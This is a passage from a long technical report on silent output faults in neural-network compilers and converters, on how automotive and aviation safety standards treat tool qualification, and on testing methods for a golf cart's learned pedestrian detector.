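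In one graph fault, a small program should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on successive calls. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so a test that called it once would have passed. In one memory fault, the program doubles an array *x*, copies it into a larger array, swaps the first two columns of the copy and adds *x* to the copy. If the doubled row is (0, 2), the swapped row is (2, 0) and the sum should be (2, 2). The compiled program returned (4, 0), which is the result if the swap also changes *x*.

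PyTorch's developers marked 296 issues as high priority in the year to April 2025. Of these, 57 (19%) concerned silent wrong outputs from the compiler, and only slightly more concerned compiler crashes. Wrong outputs made up 41% of the high-priority compiler issues, but about 16% of the 1,582 compiler bugs that remained after the first rounds of filtering. The two percentages cover different periods, but the gap suggests that developers consider a wrong output worse than the average fault.

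Li and colleagues' main example of the damage is OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They say a compiler fault prevented its training from converging, meaning that the model's error did not settle at a low level. However, the issue they cite is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0", which refers to test scores measured during training, a milder symptom than a failed run.

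The team then checked whether existing fuzzing tools could have found such faults. Fuzzing means running software on many automatically generated inputs. For a compiler, each input is a whole program, usually a small network. The researchers ran five recent tools against 77 of the 116 faults that they could reproduce. They credited a tool with finding a fault if one of its test programs failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Together the five tools caught 26 of the 77 faults (33.8%), and the best two caught 12 each.

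None of the tools caught any of the 15 graph faults. Four need a special test, such as running the compiled program repeatedly, whereas the tools compare outputs after a single run. Most of the other 11 involve ordinary Python features or changes of settings that the generated networks lack. The tools also missed a fault in a single operation, batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers and is standard in image detectors. At least one tool had generated networks with this operation, but none had used the settings that trigger the fault.

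The researchers' tool uses a language model to rewrite PyTorch's existing tests so that they resemble past faults. It found 23 new silent faults, and PyTorch's developers gave 14 of them high priority.

Reports about one part of the same compiler contain fewer silent faults. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, studied 123 faults in TorchDynamo, the part that captures the graph, and counted 88 crashes, 28 wrong results and 7 timeouts. They point out that crashes are easier to detect and report, so the true share of wrong results is probably higher.

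### Google's compiler in production

Google's XLA compiler translates networks for TPUs, the company's own AI chips. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test suite with more than 40,000 test definitions. Different number formats and array shapes expand these into nearly 200,000 cases, and one full pass runs well over a million tests. The team's newer methods have still led to fixes for more than 142 faults, with another 103 under review. Most were silent, partly because the team steered its search away from crashes.

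The test suite misses faults because the compiler can produce more versions of machine code than any fixed list of tests can cover. The compiler merges chains of operations into a fused kernel, a single block of machine code that keeps intermediate results on the chip, and cuts large arrays into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory. Each combination of merged operations, tile size and number format produces different machine code.

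The team's differential testing uses Google's existing autotuner, which compiles the same operation with many tile sizes to find the fastest. Tile size should affect speed but not the answer, so the team compares each version's output with that of the default version and investigates differences above a tolerance. They also generate random programs and compare the TPU's results with those of a slow reference program. AI agents read the compiler's source code, write tests for particular parts of it and draft small fixes, which engineers review.

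Random inputs can cause false alarms. If a test takes the square root of a negative number, the result is NaN ("not a number"). NaN does not equal anything, including itself, so two correct programs appear to give different results. Infinity can hide a fault, because two results that both overflow look the same even if one calculation was wrong. The team therefore works backwards through each program to find inputs that keep every step within a valid range. In their experience, a false-alarm rate of even 5% makes compiler engineers ignore the alerts.

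A wrong final output doesn't reveal which operation caused it. In a sample of about 200,000 production graphs, more than 40% had over 10,000 operations, even with each fused kernel counted as one. Cano and colleagues find the faulty operation as follows:

1. They split the graph into its fused kernels and run each one separately on a TPU.
2. They compare each kernel's output with an unfused version of the same operations. If the two differ, they also compare it with the reference program.
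3. If the kernel fails both comparisons, they run it again intact, pause the chip at each internal operation and read the intermediate values from its registers. The first value that differs from the reference identifies the faulty operation.

The kernel has to stay intact during debugging. The usual method inserts extra instructions that split it, so the compiler generates different machine code and the fault often disappears.

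One customer's evaluation metrics fell a hundredfold after a compiler update merged a convolution with a sum. Convolution, the main operation in image detectors such as YOLO, slides a small grid of weights across an array. The merged code visited the same output tile more than once, and should have stored a partial sum on the first visit and added to it on later ones. The compiler normally keeps a record of the tiles it has visited, but to save a few bytes it left out the record whenever one loop ran only once. Another loop ran twice, so the second visit overwrote the first partial sum. For example, partial sums of 3 and 4 would give 4 instead of 7.

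The daily comparisons had detected this fault a few days before it affected the customer, but the engineers had not yet released a fix. They prioritized a similar finding soon afterwards, and a fix was already on the way when another customer's search system silently lost about 30% of its top results.

Another fault resembles the overflow in the braking routine. The source code changed only element 5 of a 300-element array, but the compiled program also changed element 261. The compiler had numbered the elements with 8-bit integers, which repeat after 256 values, so elements 5 and 261 had the same number.

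Of the faults that automated testing found and engineers fixed, 43% were in the compiler's lowest layer, which generates instructions for the chip. If other compilers have a similar share of their faults there, testing a detector on a desktop computer would miss many of the faults that affect it on the vehicle's chip.

### From a source line to a wrong tensor

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. One of the silent faults that Google's method located starts with a line of code that measures rounding error:

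*r* = *x* − float32(float16(*x*))

The inner conversion rounds *x* to a 16-bit number, the outer one converts the result back to 32 bits, and the subtraction leaves what the rounding removed. Such lines occur in quantisation-aware training, which simulates rounding while the network trains so that it loses less accuracy when it is quantised later.

Suppose *x* is 0.1. The nearest 16-bit number is about 0.0999756, so *r* should be about 0.0000244. The compiler first turns the line into a graph and optimises it. The optimised graph still contains both conversions, so an engineer who inspected it would find nothing wrong. The compiler then generates machine code for the fused kernel. By default it keeps intermediate values in 32-bit registers, and here it skips both conversions. The register that should hold 0.0999756 still holds 0.1, so the subtraction gives 0.

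The same thing happened to every other value, so all 131,072 numbers in the resulting tensor were zero. On the reference platform, at least 93.7% were nonzero. Nothing crashed, because zero is a valid result of a subtraction.

Splitting the kernel hid this fault too, because the separate pieces pass their intermediate values through memory in 16-bit form, which happens to do the missing rounding. After finding the faulty conversions, the team forced 16-bit rounding in that one kernel, and the results matched the reference exactly.

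### Fuzzing TVM and ONNX Runtime

The golf cart has no TPU, so its engineers would more likely use ONNX Runtime, which optimises and runs ONNX files, or TVM, an open-source compiler for many kinds of chip. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both, along with PyTorch's compiler. The tests found 25 new faults, 24 of them within a month. Fifteen were crashes and the other ten were silent, six of them in PyTorch and four in ONNX Runtime. Developers have fixed seven of the 25, confirmed another twelve and declined to fix one.

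One of the silent faults involves softmax, an operation that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The test program sums them and rounds the total down to a whole number. PyTorch's compiler replaces the sum with exactly 1, so the compiled program returns 1. Without the compiler, rounding errors can make the sum slightly less than 1, and the program then returns 0. The compiled result is mathematically correct, but the fuzzer reports a fault because the two versions disagree, and PyTorch's developers confirmed it. Differential testing can only detect disagreement, so people have to decide which version to treat as correct. For a detector, the uncompiled version is a sensible choice if the engineers used it to measure the detector's performance.

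The number of failed tests is a poor measure of the number of faults. When Feng and colleagues ran an older fuzzer on ONNX Runtime, 10,000 generated programs produced 276 crash reports, all caused by two faults. Their own fuzzer stores a description of each known fault and avoids generating programs that match it. In one comparison, this reduced the crash reports for TVM from 254 to 25.

Fuzzers also leave much of a compiler untested. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* that one fuzzer, which generates random valid networks, reached less than a quarter of the branches in TVM's optimisation code in 12 hours. Their alternative inserts fragments of the developers' own tests into randomly generated networks. In two weeks it found 56 new faults in TVM and ONNX Runtime, of which developers confirmed 42 and fixed 24. Several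 recent methods have each found 20 or more new faults in heavily used tools, so many more probably remain.

### How often faults reach a perception model

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026), the largest of the bug studies, covers faults in which the compiler or runtime incorrectly tracks what data a piece of memory holds or when it is safe to use. It selected 264 reports from 7,509 public records and traced 149 separate causes that developers had repaired. About a third of these (48) were in the runtime rather than the compiler. In one case, the compiler and runtime system IREE reused a block of memory for new parameters without copying the new values into it, so the program calculated with the old ones. If this happened to a detector's weights, a hash of the weights file would not reveal it, because the file would be correct.

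The table compares the share of wrong outputs in five collections.

| Study | Collection | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 123 repaired faults in PyTorch's graph capture | 23% |
| Jajal and colleagues | 200 closed issues about ONNX converters | 33% |
| Feng and colleagues | 25 faults found by one fuzzer | 40% |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 138 high-priority issues about PyTorch's compiler | 41% |
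| *TensorBound* | 264 reports of memory mix-ups and similar faults | 64% |

Much of the variation probably comes from how the researchers chose their cases. *TensorBound* draws its PyTorch issues only from those the developers had already labelled as silent, which raises the share of wrong outputs. The researchers say their collections don't show how common such defects are.

These percentages are not failure rates, because calculating a rate would require knowing how many networks people had converted or compiled, including those that worked, and how many faults nobody noticed. Users report a silent fault only if they compare outputs or suspect a score is wrong, and they may not notice that a detector misses slightly more pedestrians. The closest figure to a rate is the 1% of real models whose outputs changed in the ONNX experiment, but it covers only conversion and includes differences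 too small to matter. Fuzzing can overstate the risk, because a fault that occurs in a strange generated network may never affect a real one.

Much of this evidence also comes from work on language models, which use different operations from image detectors and run on different hardware from a vehicle's computer. The golf cart's engineers can get more direct evidence by comparing their trained and deployed models on images from the site, but they will find a fault only if one of those images triggers it.

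## How safety standards decide whether a tool can be trusted

Tool qualification is the process of showing, under a safety standard, that a specific version of a development tool, with particular settings, can be relied on for a stated purpose. A compiler with known faults can still be usable if engineers check its output or have good evidence that it works for their purpose. Under the standards for cars and aircraft, a tool needs qualification only if its errors could reach the product, or hide an error in it, without anyone noticing.

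### The ISO 26262 scheme for cars

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, and its part 8 sets out how to assess software tools. A golf cart on private ground falls outside its scope, but the cart's engineers could still follow the procedure:

1. They describe the tool's version, settings and intended use.
2. They rate the tool impact. It is TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2.
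3. They rate the tool error detection. It is TD1 if they have high confidence that the development process will prevent or detect the wrong output, TD2 if they have medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.
4. They combine the two ratings into a tool confidence level. TI1 always gives TCL1. With TI2, the ratings TD1, TD2 and TD3 give TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3.

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means engineers need more evidence about the tool, not that the tool has earned more confidence. TCL1 requires no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods: evidence from earlier use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool by testing, and development of the tool to a safety standard. The choice also depends on the hazard, which the standard grades from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. At TCL3, it highly recommends evidence from earlier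 use and evaluation of the supplier's development process for ASIL A and B, and validation by testing and development to a safety standard for ASIL C and D.

Earlier use counts as evidence that a tool can be trusted only if the version and conditions of use are comparable and someone has systematically recorded the malfunctions. PyTorch's popularity doesn't meet the last condition, because users seldom notice silent faults. Neural-network compilers are also hard to validate. Even Google's very large test suite for XLA missed more than a hundred faults.

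ISO 26262 gives no numbers for "high" and "medium" confidence, so each rating depends on assumptions about later checks. The table gives ratings for four tools the cart's engineers might use.

| Tool | Impact | Detection | Level | Assumption behind the rating | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | TI2: wrong weights end up on the cart | TD3 | TCL3 | The only check is the detector's test score, which cannot separate a small fault from chance | Tests that expose every harmful fault would give TD1 and TCL1 |
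| ONNX exporter | TI2: the file may contain a different network | TD2 | TCL2 | Engineers compare outputs before and after export on thousands of site images, but some faults need other inputs | Without the comparison, TD3 and TCL3 |
| Inference compiler | TI2: the program may compute something else | TD2 | TCL2 | Engineers run the full test set on the cart's own chip and compare raw outputs with the uncompiled model's | Testing only on a desktop computer would give TD3 and TCL3 |
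| Neural network verifier | TI2: it may declare a fragile network robust | TD1 | TCL1 | The verifier writes out its proof, and a small separate program checks every step | Without a checkable proof, TD3 and TCL3 |

The verifier gets the lowest level only because the engineers rely on the proof checker instead. They must rate the checker too, but it can be much smaller than the verifier.

The training framework needs a second rating if the engineers use it to count missed pedestrians. The count is much easier to check than the training, because an engineer can write a separate counting program and compare the results.

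### The DO-330 scheme for aircraft

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. The first decision is whether a tool needs qualification. It does if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. Ordinary C compilers usually go unqualified in aviation because engineers test the compiled program against its requirements.

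The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied the same principle to tools that use AI. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that such tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

DO-178C assigns a tool that needs qualification one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), based on what the tool's errors could do and how critical the software is. Software levels A to D correspond to failures with catastrophic, hazardous, major and minor consequences.

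| Software level | The tool could insert an error | The tool could miss an error, and its result justifies dropping other checks or development steps | The tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-330 then specifies the work required at each level. TQL-1 requires about as much discipline as Level A airborne software. TQL-5 requires a statement of what the tool must do in its intended use and tests showing that it does so, but no evidence of how the supplier developed it.

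For a Level C landing aid, a training framework, exporter or compiler would need TQL-3 if nobody verified its output. A neural network verifier would need only TQL-5, even if engineers used its proofs to justify fewer tests. The aviation scheme is therefore much stricter with tools that can introduce faults into the product than with tools that can only miss them. ISO 26262 puts both kinds in TI2 and bases the required confidence in a tool on how likely its errors are to be detected.

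Under DO-330, engineers qualify a tool by testing it against its requirements. This works badly for a training framework, because they can require it to multiply two arrays correctly and test that, but they have no such requirement for the weights it produces. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that examined the limits of DO-330 for machine learning and recommended adjustments for data management and training.

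### Does the training framework need qualification?

One side of the dispute would certify the trained model but not the training process. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, take this position for a vision-based landing aid. Under their proposal, a quality team keeps a certification dataset that the developers never see. An applicant must be able to trace that dataset and the architecture, settings and weights needed to rebuild the model. Durand and colleagues argue that these are enough to verify the model's performance and robustness, much as inspectors certify hardware. They also advise recording the training data, software versions and seeds so that engineers can repeat an experiment, but they don't require this for certification.

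Their proposal also limits how much depends on the network. In their illustrative hazard analysis, missing the runway is a "major" failure with a permitted probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach. Conventional subsystems monitor the network's output and keep it within bounds.

Others doubt that tests of the finished model can replace control over its development. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that learning could introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent. Engineers can't trace a model's individual weights to requirements as they can each line of conventional avionics code. Sridhar and colleagues also say that machine learning needs thorough certification of the development activities, although they accept less of it for low-criticality systems.

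A simple calculation supports the doubts about testing. Suppose the cart's detector must find 99.9% of pedestrians, and the test set contains 10,000 of them, eight of whom use wheelchairs. If a training fault makes the detector miss all eight but it finds everyone else, it scores 99.92% and passes.

However, a qualified framework would not prevent this failure either, because qualifying the framework does not correct the training data. If the training set contains hardly any wheelchair users, a fault-free framework can produce the same detector. The causes Vidot and colleagues mention are poor data management, such as biased or mislabelled data, and an inadequate learning process.

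Chance variation between training runs further weakens the case for qualifying the framework. Pham and colleagues found that identical runs can differ widely in performance on a single category, so engineers already need tests that can reject a model that turned out badly by chance. Tests that can do this for every category that matters can also reject a model that a framework fault has damaged equally. If the tests are too weak for that, a bad model could pass them even when the framework is qualified.

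The argument for testing the result is therefore stronger for accidental training faults, but a single average score isn't enough. The test set must contain enough wheelchair users, children and members of other groups to score each group separately. It must not share the training set's labelling errors, and the counting program must not share the framework's faults. Neither testing nor a qualified framework would stop someone from tampering with the labels, so the engineers would also need controls on who can change the data and the tools.

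EASA's machine learning guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), requires evidence about both the training process and the trained model. Applicants record the training curves, provide evidence that the training is reproducible, and analyse how stable it is when data points, labels or starting weights change. They then test the trained model on a separate test set. The training evidence can reveal a process that gives erratic results, but it would miss a fault that acts the same way in every run, such as the radar module that always read the wrong coordinates.

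The guidance also covers models that someone else trained, like the YOLO network on the golf cart. The applicant may rely on the supplier's documentation for most of the training objectives. Where the documentation is insufficient, the applicant must meet those objectives directly, which may be impossible without the original data. The applicant must also analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. The cart's engineers could do this only partly for a category such as "bed".

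Sridhar and colleagues tried to measure process and result on one scale. They score development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management from 0 to 100 and take a weighted sum. They applied the method to a YOLOv8 detector that classifies military and civilian vehicles from the air, and marked down its dataset partly because some records lacked details of lighting and weather. But a strong activity can make up for a weak one in a weighted sum. With equal weights, a development score of 60 and three perfect scores average 90, which counts as "Optimal Assurance", although 60 alone would count as "Limited". An assurance case would show that the weak development evidence left a claim unsupported.

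### Freezing the trained model

Engineers can avoid part of the dispute by drawing a line at the end of training. They write down exactly what the trained network computes and treat that description as the specification for everything that follows. The exporter and compiler then have a right answer to match, even though the training framework never had one. In EASA's guidance, the work proceeds roughly as follows:

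1. The engineers finish verifying the trained model and capture its description.
2. They set requirements for the implementation, including its memory use, its worst-case execution time and how far its outputs may differ from the trained model's.
3. They identify every conversion and optimisation, together with the software and hardware that performs it, and validate its effect on the model.
4. They verify that the properties they want to keep have survived. EASA expects this to need specific methods, such as formal ones.
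5. They run the test set again on the deployed model, explain any differences, and repeat the tests of stability and robustness.
6. They test the deployed model on its target hardware, and then within its subsystem with the sensors connected.

The engineers must also assess differences between the training computer and the platform on which they verify the deployed model, such as different mathematical libraries. EASA waives this analysis if they verify all the model's properties on the target hardware, so they have good reason to test on the cart's own chip. EASA says graphics processors still need specific guidance, because existing hardware guidance does not account for features such as their non-deterministic pipelines.

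The description has to be more exact than a diagram of layers. Suppose it says only that a layer halves the width of an array by linear interpolation, and one row contains 10, 20, 30 and 40. Three common conventions for aligning the old and new positions give three different results:

- If the centres of the pixels line up, the new row is 15 and 35.
- If the first and last pixels line up, it is 10 and 40.
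- If the program samples every second position from the left edge, it is 10 and 30.

Each result is a correct linear interpolation under its own convention, so a test can't show that a compiler is wrong until the description specifies which convention to use.

EASA requires any optimisation that changes the model's behaviour or performance to go back to the training stage for verification. For a detector that will run with 8-bit weights, it therefore makes sense to freeze the model after quantisation. Engineers can then also require identical results from integer additions, instead of choosing a tolerance, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order if nothing overflows. They still have to specify how the program rounds when it rescales the totals.

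Layers that keep floating-point numbers usually still need a tolerance. Even a small difference can push a score across the acceptance threshold, so the engineers should compare the final lists of boxes as well as the raw numbers.

Freezing a network does not correct errors made before it was frozen. If the network has learned to ignore wheelchair users, a perfect exporter and compiler will preserve that behaviour.

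### SONNX and ACETONE

An ONNX file is a natural basis for the frozen description, but the documentation of some ONNX operations is ambiguous. A working group in the ONNX community is developing a safety-related profile, called SONNX, to remove these ambiguities. The profile restricts the format to a subset of operations, defines each one precisely, and provides reference code that engineers can use to check an implementation.

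A restricted format could help with both exporting and compiling a network. An exporter would have to reject a network that uses an operation outside the subset, and two compiler teams would work from the same definition. Engineers would still have to test the combinations of operations in their own detector, given what Jajal and colleagues found about converters.

In 2022, researchers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the University of Toulouse and Airbus presented ACETONE, a code generator that turns a description of a trained feed-forward network into plain C. It aims to preserve what the network computes, keep the code traceable to the network's layers, and let engineers calculate the worst-case execution time. A reviewer can compare the loops for a convolution with its formula. If engineers verify the generated C as they would handwritten code, the aviation scheme does not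 require them to qualify the generator. They could also try to qualify it, which is more realistic for a small program than for a compiler such as TVM.

Aviation has a precedent in SCADE, a tool for designing control software whose C code generator has reached TQL-1. Its input language has a precise meaning and excludes constructs that would make the generated code hard to predict. SONNX and ACETONE apply a similar approach to neural networks.

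The drawback is that plain sequential code runs slowly. Suppose a small detector needs eight billion arithmetic operations per image, and the code performs two billion per second on one processor core. Each image then takes four seconds, during which the cart travels 20 metres at full speed. Optimising compilers avoid such delays, but their output is harder to review. Small generators are therefore more practical for compact networks than for a full-size camera detector.

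### The state of the rules in December 2026

In aviation, the most specific standard for learned components is still a draft. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, is developing it with the US-based SAE International as ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE's first ballot had already produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's status page for the working group, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

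The August 2025 draft of the first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and it excludes information security and human factors. It also goes no higher than Level C, so engineers could not use it for a learned sensor whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A landing aid like the one in Durand and colleagues' example would qualify, because they rate a missed runway as a major failure.

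The draft introduces the "ML constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Engineers assure the constituent as a whole. For the cart, it would include both the network and the code that resizes the image, so a team could not assure the network and overlook the stretched image it receives. Requirements set at system level govern performance, data quality and the development process. Durand and colleagues explain that such standards have no legal force, but regulators often accept them as a means of compliance.

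EASA's own rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

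The concept papers are guidance that prepares for these rules. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent. Advanced automation would include an aircraft equivalent of a driverless golf cart.

Issue 02 requires applicants to keep the training, validation and test sets under configuration management, along with all the tools that transformed the data. Applicants must confirm that the test set covers the whole operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. They must also evaluate performance for every pair of values of the parameters that define this domain. Five parameters, such as weather and light, with four values each give 160 pairs, compared with 1,024 full combinations. Because testing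 pairs doesn't cover every combination, a detector that fails only when snow, dusk and a dirty lens occur together could still pass.

For cars, the current document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It treats the dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. A separate chapter covers confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, which extends the ISO 26262 question of tool confidence to training software. As a Publicly Available Specification, the document is provisional, and ISO must convert or withdraw it after at most six years.

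In June 2026, ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on the use of Linux in safety applications, still listed the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800. It also listed a draft of ISO 22440 on functional safety and AI systems, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ISO 22440 covers functional safety in general and is a separate document from ISO/PAS 8800.

Meanwhile, a change in May 2026 took machinery and its AI safety components, including some machines that resemble the cart, out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors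 or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards during the transition, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

### Certificates and their scope

Approvals of complete vehicles are the clearest examples of certified products with learned perception. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Drive Pilot, an automated driving system from Mercedes-Benz that uses cameras, radar and lidar, under UN Regulation 157. The approval covered only lane keeping in the approved vehicle, on motorways at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over on request. A supplier could not move the pedestrian detector to a different type of vehicle and rely on the same approval, and the approval did not qualify the framework or compiler for other projects.

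In aviation, the landing aid of Durand and colleagues and the vehicle detector of Sridhar and colleagues are research demonstrations of proposed certification methods. EASA selected ten AI systems for a competition at its September 2026 conference, but selection does not certify a system. Ryan describes three of the ten, none of which is a learned sensor: a decision aid for pilots, a system for analysing safety reports and an assistant for certification engineers.

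## Testing the learned sensor

A test needs an input and a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. For the braking routine, the oracle is the formula, so with the cart at full speed and an obstacle 7 metres away, the routine must return "brake". For a new camera image, the oracle is normally a person who draws the boxes.

### Held-out images

The cart's engineers run the detector on labelled images kept out of training. They count a pedestrian as found if a predicted box overlaps the labelled one by more than a set limit, often 0.5 on the overlap measure that the box filter uses. The result is a detection rate for images like those in the test set. Wrong labels distort this rate, as they did for KITTI, and it doesn't measure how the detector performs in conditions that the test set leaves out.

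*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) tested a small YOLO detector on 1,000 street images from the Zenseact Open Dataset. Only two were night scenes, and a random sample of 200 contained neither, so the detection rate on that sample would not measure performance at night. Hüger's protocol sorts the images into "risk slices", such as night, glare, crowds, and people who are far away or close to vehicles. It weights each slice by its danger, selects the 200 images with the highest total weight, and requires the engineer to state which slices contain too few images to support a conclusion.

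Of the 200 images selected this way, 98.5% showed a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of the random sample. Most of that difference arises because Hüger counts a miss only when the image falls in at least one slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 fell in none, so a random sample could reach only about 37%. The detector also missed more than 85% of the labelled pedestrians in every sample, which made failures easy to find. The slices for crowds, small figures and people near vehicles have another weakness: they are defined by boxes from the detector under test. An image in which the detector finds nobody can't enter those slices, even if it contains many people.

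The selected set still contained only the two night images, because a selection rule can only choose from images that have been recorded. For the cart, the most useful part of the protocol is therefore the requirement to report limited evidence. If the test set has 40 dusk images, the engineers should print that number beside the detection rate for dusk.

### Metamorphic testing

Engineers would like to test on far more images than people can label. Metamorphic testing works without labels by checking how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that finds lesions in a medical image. If someone extends the image with an extra region, the program should still find every lesion it found before, and testers can check this without knowing how many lesions there are.

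For the golf cart, a natural relation is that adding fog must not remove a pedestrian 10 metres away. The engineers take a clear image in which the detector found the pedestrian, add artificial fog and run the detector again. A simple model of fog dims each point of the scene and mixes in the brightness of the fog itself:

new = *t*·old + (1 − *t*)·fog, with *t* = e^(−3*d*/*V*)

Here *d* is the distance to the point and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the original contrast remains. Suppose the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, the wall just behind it 140, and the fog 200. With a visibility of 50 metres, *t* is 0.55 at a distance of 10 metres. The coat's brightness becomes 123 and the wall's 167. The difference shrinks from 80 to 44, but a person could still see the pedestrian, so a detector that no longer detects the pedestrian fails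 the test.

With a visibility of 5 metres, *t* is 0.0025. Coat and wall both round to 200, so the image no longer contains the pedestrian. The relation is now wrong, because nothing in the image would support a detection. The detector should instead signal that the image is unusable, and the operational design domain should exclude such fog so that the cart stays parked.

The engineers must set a limit somewhere between these two cases. At a visibility of 10 metres, for example, coat and wall differ by only 4 brightness levels, and camera noise could hide that difference. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human performance. By this standard, a change that doesn't affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including blur, brightness and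 frost. The researchers measured each visible change on a scale from 0 to 1. For frost, they concluded that a classifier's accuracy should not drop for changes up to 0.84. They checked 13 well-known image classifiers against such limits and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

These limits apply to average accuracy over many images, so one changed answer doesn't break the requirement. The experiments also covered frost rather than fog, and classification rather than drawing boxes. The cart's engineers would have to run a similar trial with foggy images from their own camera.

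Testers must also decide when two detections count as the same. *TigAug* (2025), which tests traffic-light detectors, checks whether the output stays consistent after a change of weather and gives an overlap of 0.5 as an example of a threshold for a correct detection. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) warns that requiring identical boxes can cause many false alarms, because boxes drift slightly. If a box 40 pixels wide moves sideways by 2 pixels, the old and new boxes overlap by 0.90. If a distant figure's box is only 4 pixels wide, the same drift reduces the overlap to 0.33, which is below a threshold of 0.5. A sensible relation therefore allows small boxes to drift by a pixel or two.

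A broken relation doesn't show which answer was wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out that the error may be in the output for the original image, the altered image, or both. For example, if a detector mistakes a statue for a pedestrian in the clear image but not in the foggy one, the error is in the original output. A more serious problem for safety is that a relation can hold when both answers are wrong. A detector that misses a child in both the clear and foggy images satisfies the relation, and a detector that never finds anyone satisfies it on every image. Metamorphic tests can therefore add to a labelled test set but can't replace it.

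### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Engineers also need to know when they have tested enough. For conventional software they measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. A line that no test has executed could contain any fault, so low coverage is a good reason to write more tests.

Code coverage doesn't show how thoroughly a network has been tested, because the program runs the same loops over the same weights for every image. A completely black image executes almost every line, and so does an image of a crowd at dusk. Loading a different weights file changes what the detector finds but not the coverage. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the code reviews and coverage testing required by ISO 26262 don't apply to deep networks. Code coverage is still useful for the code around the network. The box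 filter, for instance, has separate branches for no boxes, one box and overlapping boxes, and the tests should execute them all.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called neuron coverage. A neuron is a small unit in the network that combines its inputs into one output number. For a set of neurons *N*, a set of test inputs *T* and a threshold *t*,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons in *N* whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (number of neurons in *N*).

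*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a network of six neurons to show how coverage depends on the activation threshold. One input pushes four of the neurons above a threshold of 0, so coverage is 0.67. When the threshold is 0.75, the same input pushes only one neuron above it, and coverage falls to 0.17.

The threshold matters just as much in real networks. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the coverage of a 19-layer image classifier fell from 88% to 17% on the same images when the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.9. Coverage also varies widely between studies. *DeepXplore* reported that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, while *Towards Improved Testing For Deep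 Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of them.

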